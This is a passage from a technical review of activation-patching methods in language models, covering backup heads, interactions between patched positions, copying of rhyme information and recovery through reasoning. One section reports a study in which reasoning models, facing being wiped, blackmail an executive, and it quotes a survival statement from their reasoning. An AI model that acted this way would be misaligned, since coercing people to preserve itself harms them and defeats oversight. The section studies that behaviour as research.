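They differ in how they respond to a half-strength signal and in what they do in the intact model. Gong and colleagues' data are relevant to both, because they also weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter. As they did so, the extra damage from ablating a documented backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases are nearly equal, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' straight line and is evidence against a switch that turns on at some threshold. However, the first value is positive, so on average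 these heads already helped a little in the intact model rather than opposing the answer.

A negative slope can indicate either a gradual backup or a component that was opposing the signal. A head that contributes 0.05 at full signal and 0.10 at none is a counterweight by Ahmad and colleagues' definition, although most people would call it a gradual backup. Their law separates gradual responses from sudden ones. Whether a component was opposing the signal depends on the sign of its contribution in the intact model. By that test, L10H7 and L11H2 are clear cases of released opposition, and they account for much of the compensation in the names task. L10H2, whose contribution rises from 0.05 to 0.31, looks more like a backup.

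We can be less sure that the response is linear than that it is gradual. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to three doses and then predicted the responses at two doses in between, which any smooth curve could do, and a quadratic curve predicted them better. The points are also averages over many prompts. If a head switched on suddenly in each prompt but at different doses, the average would still rise smoothly, so curves for single prompts would be a stronger test.

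After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the eight documented backups at their normal outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This shows that the response of these heads matters, but it does not decide the question. Freezing a counterweight would also lower the logit difference, because the head would keep opposing a signal that had become weaker.

Comparing noising with denoising helps distinguish proportional cancellation from an OR arrangement. If a head adds 1 to the logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7 of whatever the head adds, noising the head lowers the logit by 0.3 and denoising it raises the logit by 0.3, so there is no interaction. Proportional cancellation therefore makes a head look weak in both tests, while an OR arrangement makes it look weak only under noising. L9H9 has an effect of 0.294 under noising and 2.575 under denoising, which proportional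 cancellation alone can't explain.

The two studies are still compatible, because they used different corrupted prompts. Ahmad and colleagues swapped the two names, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that the interactions nearly vanish with that corruption. The large interaction for L9H9 appears when the corrupted prompt has three other names. One likely reason is that a head such as L10H7 suppresses a name by attending to it earlier in the text. If "Mary" isn't in the corrupted prompt, the head can't suppress it, and nothing counteracts a denoised L9H9.

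For the names task, the evidence favours opposition that is always present and heads that work in parallel over spare heads that become active when others are disrupted. It is unclear whether this holds elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues studied only answers read at a single token and say that generation remains an open question. Either way, a small noising effect is poor evidence that a component does nothing.

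### Patching many positions together

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that when an experimenter noises a set of components together,

joint effect = sum of the single effects + sum of the interactions of every group of two or more

A set of n components contains 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more. Two components have one such group, three have four, and ten have 1,013. The theorem holds for any set of components, so the output of one head at one token can count as a component. Patching that head at 20 generated tokens then involves 1,048,555 possible interactions. Extending the result to long outputs is an inference, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions only between whole heads and MLP layers, for one-token answers.

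Suppose any one of five positions can supply the information that a later token needs. Only noising all five changes the output, so even an experimenter who tests every pair would find nothing. If the later token instead needs all five positions, noising any one of them has an effect of 1. The five individual effects then sum to 5, although noising all the positions together also has an effect of only 1.

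Interactions between positions affect any method that adds up scores over tokens, including those in a labelled span or a sentence. The sum equals the effect of patching the whole span only if the interactions are zero or cancel. The experimenter can check this with one extra run that patches the whole span at once. A joint effect well above the sum suggests that the positions are redundant, and one well below it suggests that they depend on each other. A close match is less informative, since positive and negative interactions may have cancelled.

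Patching 20 tokens is also likely to produce larger interactions than patching one. The size of an interaction depends on how far the patch shifts each part of the residual stream, and patching more tokens changes more of the activations that later tokens attend to. Interactions would be larger still if the donor and recipient states came from very different texts.

Conditional co-ablation could be adapted to positions by treating one sentence as the primary set and the others as candidates. For a ten-sentence text scored by teacher forcing, this would take 20 runs per prompt. The comparison would show which sentences matter more once the chosen one is corrupted. But if two of the other sentences back each other up, it would still understate the importance of both, because each would compensate when the other is corrupted.

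## Information copied to other positions or written again later

Suppose a model reasons about a train that covers 60 km in 45 minutes and writes that its speed is 80 km/h. An experimenter patches the hidden state at "80", and the final answer stays the same. The model may never have used that state, but it may also have copied the speed to another token at a layer below the patched one, or calculated it again later from the distance and time in the question. Backup heads can hide a component's importance within one forward pass, and in a long text, copying and recalculation can hide it too.

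### A rhyme that moves to another token

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used rhyming couplets to find where a model keeps information that it needs several words later. A typical prompt contains the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break, and the model writes the second line. To rhyme, it needs the sound of "fright", which it could get from the word itself or, if attention has copied the information there, from the line break.

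The experiment copied one state at a time from a donor run into a recipient run whose first line ended in a different word, and measured how many of the new lines rhymed with the donor's word. In one pair, the recipient's line ended in "doom" and the donor's in "dread", and a patched run continued "when suddenly they heard a creaking bed". The experiment used five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples per pair for each combination of layer and position.

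In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word in the lower layers changed the rhyme, but this effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it produced the donor's rhyme in 63 per cent of the lines. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word remained effective throughout the network, and patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer.

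| What the experimenter patches | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Last word, low layer | Changes the rhyme | Changes the rhyme |
| Last word, well above layer 30 | Little effect | Changes the rhyme |
| Line break, low layer | Little effect | Little effect |
| Line break, layer 33 | Changes the rhyme | Little effect |

An experimenter who tested only the first line's last word in the upper layers would conclude that Gemma doesn't use that word to choose the rhyme. Testing only the line break would suggest that Qwen and Llama have no information about the rhyme when they start the second line, although new tokens can still get it from the last word. Testing only the last word in the lower layers would make all three models look the same.

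In Gemma, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of the copying. Patching any single head at the line break had no measurable effect, presumably because the others still copied the original rhyme. Patching the three heads that attend most strongly to the last word together had almost no effect, but patching all five produced the donor's rhyme in 46 per cent of the lines. To isolate the route from the last word through these heads, Ma and Rui changed only the last word's state, saved the heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted them into an otherwise normal run. The rate rose to 57 per cent, or nine tenths of the effect of replacing the whole state.

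A model can contain a copy of information that it doesn't use. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a linear classifier could also predict the rhyme from the state at the line break, where patching had no effect. Finding a readable copy is therefore not enough to explain why a patch at the original position failed, and the experimenter has to patch the copy too.

Large effects at two positions don't show that the copies are independent. When Ma and Rui patched every layer at a single position, the donor's rhyme appeared in 85 per cent of Gemma's lines if they patched the last word and 67 per cent if they patched the line break. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent because the information passes through both positions. A change at the last word is copied to the line break, and a change at the line break overrides what was copied from the last word.

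The experiment used only five prompt pairs, and the rates at layer 33 ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs. But a steering experiment with far more data gave the same pattern in all three models. Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B showed the move to the line break, so a site found in one model may not work in another, even within the same family.

### Why the patched layer matters

In the landmark prompts, information moved in a similar way, from the name to the last word. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found this movement in three models, using sentences about who sees whom.

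*Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged states between a base model and a further-trained version while they judged whether a human or an AI had written a text. Below layer 12, exchanging the states at all positions had the clearest effect, and exchanging only those at the instruction before the text transferred a third to a half of the difference in several layers. From layer 14 onward, exchanging the states at the text had no effect. Taken alone, this last result would suggest that the models judge a text's origin without using the text.

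A patch at one layer leaves the lower layers' keys and values in place at the same token, so later tokens can still read the original information there. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) prevent this in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* by patching many layers. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they pass the name's state through only a few chosen layers, such as 4 and 8. In the skipped layers, they insert the states from a prompt about Bill Gates, so later tokens that read from those layers can find only information about Gates. If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary.

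They also hold the name's state fixed above a certain layer to find out when it needs no more processing. For most of the facts they studied in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, at least two different sets of layers were each enough to compute the fact. The alternative set had more layers and extended higher than the one the model normally uses. So even when no information has moved to another token, a model may be able to compute the same fact in other layers after a patch disrupts the usual ones.

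### A deleted step that returns

A model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunities to replace lost information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) intervened on one reasoning step at a time, for instance by deleting it, and left the other steps intact. This had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases. The paper attributes the result to redundancy between steps, but the same result would occur if the steps were unnecessary.

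Resampling can separate these explanations. In the train example, suppose the question asks how long the train needs for 200 km, and the model is right in 95 of 100 runs when the sentence about its speed is present. The experimenter deletes that sentence and everything after it, makes the model start with a different sentence, and samples 100 continuations. The invented results are:

| What happens to the speed | Runs | Right answers |
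|---|---|---|
| The model states it later | 80 | 76 |
| The model never states it | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 81 |

The deletion lowers accuracy by only 14 percentage points, from 95% to 81%. But when the speed never reappears, only a quarter of the answers are right, 70 points lower than without the deletion. The average effect is small mainly because the model easily replaces the deleted step.

Simply discarding the 80 runs would bias the comparison, because a model that never calculates the speed may already have misunderstood the question. It is better to go to the place where the speed returns, resample from there, and repeat until it stays away. If it returns with probability 0.8 each time, the experimenter will see it return an average of

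0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4

times before getting a run without it.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, call this number the sentence's resilience. They compare sentences by their embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, and treat a sentence as a return of the original if the similarity exceeds a threshold. They also measure the sentence's effect on the outcome:

effect = KL(outcomes without the sentence ‖ outcomes with it)

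The basic version requires only that the replacement sentence differ in meaning from the original. The stricter version also requires that no later sentence repeat the original meaning.

They applied both versions to four reasoning models in a test scenario where the model, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 reasoning chains that ended in blackmail and resampled each sentence 100 times. With the basic measure, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important. With the stricter one, sentences that formed a plan stood out. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience, at about one to four returns, and almost no effect (0.001 to 0.003).

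The result for plans is partly circular, because a model that blackmails someone will usually write down a plan to do so, and removing every such sentence also removes much of the behaviour itself. This problem doesn't explain the low effect of statements about survival, so that finding is more informative. However, it is evidence only about the written sentences, since a hidden representation with the same content could influence the model without appearing in the text.

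### Why edited sentences had little effect

Many experimenters edit a chain of reasoning instead of resampling it. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or similar thoughts, and measured how often the model still chose blackmail. Sentences written by hand, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in another context had effects clustered near zero. On-policy sentences, which the model had sampled at that point and which had the intended meaning, had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

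They suggest that unfamiliar text triggers error correction, or that the model ignores it. After a sentence about who could start the wipe, for example, they inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The model simply went on to describe the executive's keycard. An automatic judge also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion:

| Source of the inserted sentence | No immediate effect | Immediate change of plan |
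|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 62.0% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% |

Immediate changes of plan differed only slightly, but the final outcomes differed much more. One explanation is that the models often changed direction after an edited sentence but later returned to the original plan. The judge's criterion may also have been loose, since it counted a switch from one way of stopping the executive to another as a change of plan.

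The advantage of on-policy text may not hold generally. On mathematics problems, resampled sentences had no immediate effect in 32.3 per cent of cases, compared with 9.2 per cent for sentences written by hand. Some of the difference in the blackmail scenario could also come from content, because a sentence sampled in context can contain an objection to a particular idea, while a prepared one expresses only general doubt. Similarly, a state patched in from a different text may have little effect because later tokens do not use it, even if the state it replaced was important.

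Information can also enter later text without being recognizably stated. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion. They chose 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and moved the first few sentences of each into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence.

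If an experimenter patches the hint's tokens halfway through the reasoning, much of the hint's influence may remain in the text already written. But reasoning that ends in a given answer should push a model towards that answer whether or not a hint led to it. A useful control would be to transplant sentences from chains that reached the same wrong answer without the hint.

### Written reasoning after a head ablation

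Writing can also make up for damage to the model's internal computation. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, show a vision-language model two images that share a pattern, such as small, large, small. The model then chooses between an image that repeats the pattern with new objects and one that reuses the old objects in a different pattern. The experimenters set the outputs of selected attention heads in Gemma-4-26B to zero and compared direct answers with answers after written reasoning:

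| Heads set to zero | Pattern chosen, direct answer | Pattern chosen, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The strongest one | 86.7% | 100% |
| The strongest three | 50% | 100% |

Each question has two options, so chance is 50 per cent. The three heads would have looked irrelevant if the experimenters had tested only written answers, and indispensable if they had tested only direct answers. Each figure comes from 60 answers (30 questions, each asked with the options in both orders), and the contrast is too large to be due to sampling.

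The heads' contribution is less clear. Because every question appears with its options in both orders, a model that always answered "A" would also score exactly 50 per cent. Minegishi and colleagues found the heads by swapping their outputs, at the position where the model answers, between prompts where A was correct and prompts where B was correct. The strongest head is in layer 28, close to the output. The heads might therefore carry the choice of letter rather than the pattern.

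In that case, the ablated model could still recognize the pattern, write it down, and use other heads to copy the answer from its own text. Alternatively, the heads may detect the pattern, and the written descriptions may let the model detect it in another way. Minegishi and colleagues leave the mechanism open. One could test these explanations by reading the letters the ablated model gives directly and by blocking descriptions of the pattern when it reasons in writing.

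### Recovery from text that has gone wrong

A model can also write something false or irrelevant and then correct itself. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards unrelated subjects at every generated token. In one run, the model had to explain how to calculate probability but began discussing body positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation while the steering was still on.

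With steering, 7.4 per cent of the responses contained an explicit restart, and 3.8 per cent contained one that improved the answer. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses from the tested models restarted. The model may be detecting the disturbance in its hidden states, or it may only be responding to its own off-topic text.

To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave the opening of the steered, off-topic responses to an unsteered copy of the model and let it continue:

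| Condition | Responses with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic opening, no steering | 7.0–13.5% | About 95% |
| Steering throughout | 2–3% | About 50% |

The range in the upper row comes from openings of four lengths. The lower row is below the earlier 7.4 per cent because the experiment needed long off-topic openings, which excluded prompts where the model had corrected itself early. The comparison shows that the text alone can trigger a restart. Steering seems to make both restarts and successful corrections less common.

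However, the unsteered copy has an ordinary cache for the opening and also isn't steered as it continues. Keeping the steered cache but turning off the steering would separate the effects of these two differences, as in the crossed design for text and cache.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether on-topic text alone can keep a steered model on topic after a correction. Over 447 successful corrections, steered continuations scored 8.7 on average with no earlier text and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matched length. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. On-topic text therefore accounted for about half of the improvement. The rest may not be active resistance, because the 447 cases included only corrections that had succeeded. Sampling new steered continuations from just after each correction would remove this selection bias.

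There is some evidence that internal features contribute to restarts. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero lowered the restart rate from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, while the rate was 7.9 per cent when matched random features were set to zero instead. A single patch disturbs the model less than this kind of steering does, so the model may recover from it more easily.

Reasoning models recover from edited text much more often. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit at five points in the reasoning of nine models. For example, they inserted random characters into a step, replaced it with encyclopedia text, or added a false mathematical fact. In most cases, the models still gave the right answer in at least five of eight continuations. Early edits did more damage than late ones.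 All nine models had originally solved every problem, so recovery may be less common on harder ones.

Accuracy doesn't measure how much extra reasoning the model needs to recover from an edit. Noise and misleading edits could lengthen the reasoning by more than 200 per cent, so a step can look unused only because the model generated many extra tokens to replace it. Phrases of doubt such as "wait" often accompanied recovery. Paraphrasing kept the meaning but removed many of these phrases and lowered accuracy. However, paraphrasing rewrote the entire chain up to the chosen point, whereas the other edits changed or added a single step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the role of doubt.

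*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts an arithmetic error such as "3+4=6" and checks both the later reasoning and the final answer. A right answer after reasoning that never corrects the error would suggest that the model recovered in a way the text doesn't show.

### Recovery from damaged input

Garg and Beck study a related kind of recovery, which they call context restoration. Their ten-layer model learned to continue undamaged number sequences, but it also often gave the right next number when some of the numbers were wrong. By the upper layers, patching had almost all of its effect at the last position, where the effect was 17 times as large as at other undamaged positions.

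They also compared the damaged and clean runs' states at the last position. Their cosine similarity (1 means the vectors point in the same direction) stayed at about 0.95 when the damaged run answered correctly, but fell to about 0.40 by the final layer when it answered incorrectly. This shows that successful runs reached a nearly normal state before answering, but not that the model repaired the damaged tokens. If four of 40 numbers are wrong, the model may still be able to infer the rule from the other 36. In the last layer, the states are also similar partly because both runs give the same answer.

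Disabling heads in a single layer, up to all eight, left the average accuracy across the tested layers close to normal. Garg and Beck conclude that recovery doesn't depend on a particular set of heads in one layer. But the average could hide an exception. If disabling heads lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points in one layer out of ten and had no effect in the others, the average loss would be only three points.

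### Testing for the four cases

If a patch doesn't change the final answer, the original information may have been unused, copied, re-derived or corrected. To tell these apart, the experimenter can measure the effect at several delays and then use an additional intervention:

| Case | Effect soon after the patch | Effect on the final answer | Additional test and expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
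| Unused | None | None | Patching possible copies as well still changes nothing |
| Copied | Little or none | Little or none | Patching the original and its copies together changes the answer |
| Re-derived | Present | Fades when the information returns | Blocking its return makes the effect last |
| Corrected | The model writes something wrong | Fades after a reversal | Blocking the reversal lets the error reach the answer |

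Suppose a patch at the token "80" inserts the state for a train travelling at 90 km/h. In the next sentence, 60 per cent of the runs use 90, but only 2 per cent give a final answer based on it. An experimenter who scored only the final answer would see almost no effect, even though the next sentence shows that the patched state affected later tokens.

The text generated after the patch can show how the model returned to the original speed of 80. If it calculates 60 / 0.75 = 80 without mentioning the earlier value, it has re-derived the speed. If it writes "The speed is 90. Wait, that should be 80", it has corrected a mistake. To test whether this recovery affected the answer, the experimenter resamples from the sentence that restores 80 and rejects any continuation that states it again. If half of the answers now use 90, the patched state could affect the answer, but the recovery had hidden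 its effect.

Blocking text can itself do damage, so the experimenter should apply the same restriction to unpatched runs and also block unrelated sentences that occur about as often. Banning only the word "wait" is too narrow, because the model can correct itself in other words. The model might also recalculate the speed in its hidden states without writing it, in which case blocking the text would not help and the experimenter would have to patch later positions too.

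When information has been copied, the experimenter should choose which positions to patch together based on evidence of where the copies are, such as attention from the line break to the rhyme word. Patching every position is less informative and can cause new problems. In *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of models that process speech, patching the answer position shifted the output in the expected direction, but patching all positions at the same layer sometimes shifted it the opposite way. The paper describes this as normal when a patch replaces many states. However, a complete replacement between matched inputs reproduces the donor's output, so misaligned positions or an incomplete replacement may have contributed to the reversal.

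A good control for a joint patch covers the same number of positions but includes no suspected copies. The experimenter should also patch each suspected copy alone. If the original and the copy each have an effect of 0.05 and together have an effect of 0.80, each can probably substitute for the other. If the copy alone has an effect of 0.80, the information has probably moved there and later tokens no longer depend on the original.

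"Unused" is the hardest of the four to establish, because a failed joint patch may have missed a copy. The experimenter can strengthen that conclusion by showing that the same joint patch works on another prompt where the model is known to use the information.
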